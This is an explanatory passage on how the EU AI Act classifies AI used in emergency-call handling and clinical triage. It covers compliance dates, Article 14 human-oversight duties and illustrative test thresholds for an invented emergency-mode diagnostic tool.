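The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending help or sorts emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of software that monitors a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call-taker, which they class as high-risk. The cardiac-arrest model in Copenhagen seems to fit this description. The guidelines do not class software as high-risk if it only transcribes the call and picks out keywords.

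The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, but that a high-risk system needs it to comply. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and there is no formal timetable for adopting them.

The tool for the collapsed patient makes a diagnosis, so it probably falls under EU law on medical devices. If that law requires an outside body to assess the tool, the AI Act classifies it as high-risk under a separate route, whose requirements apply from a later date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because technical standards were late.

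| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Emergency-call and triage software under Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in their design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest for older systems |

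Adding an emergency mode to an older tool could count as a significant change, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the tool is exempt because of its age. The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products such as medical devices where existing product law gives equivalent protection. A developer will have to check which requirements still apply.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This supports a visible mode label and a button that ends the mode. But the article sets no minimum time for judging an answer, and a clinician with two minutes to act may have the right to disregard one without a realistic chance to judge it. The law also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale,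 and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on this among the documents the Commission has to publish.

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act sets a confidence threshold, an acceptable error rate for the added answers, a time limit for the mode or a minimum number of simulated emergencies. The designer and the hospital must choose these figures and record them before testing. For the invented tool, they could require that the upper 95% limit for the error rate is below 50% in every band the tool shows, that clinicians make more correct decisions in emergency mode than in normal mode or without the tool, and that at most one of 93 clinicians misses the hidden mode change. If the tool fails only the third requirement, the hospital can keep the threshold and redesign the signal.
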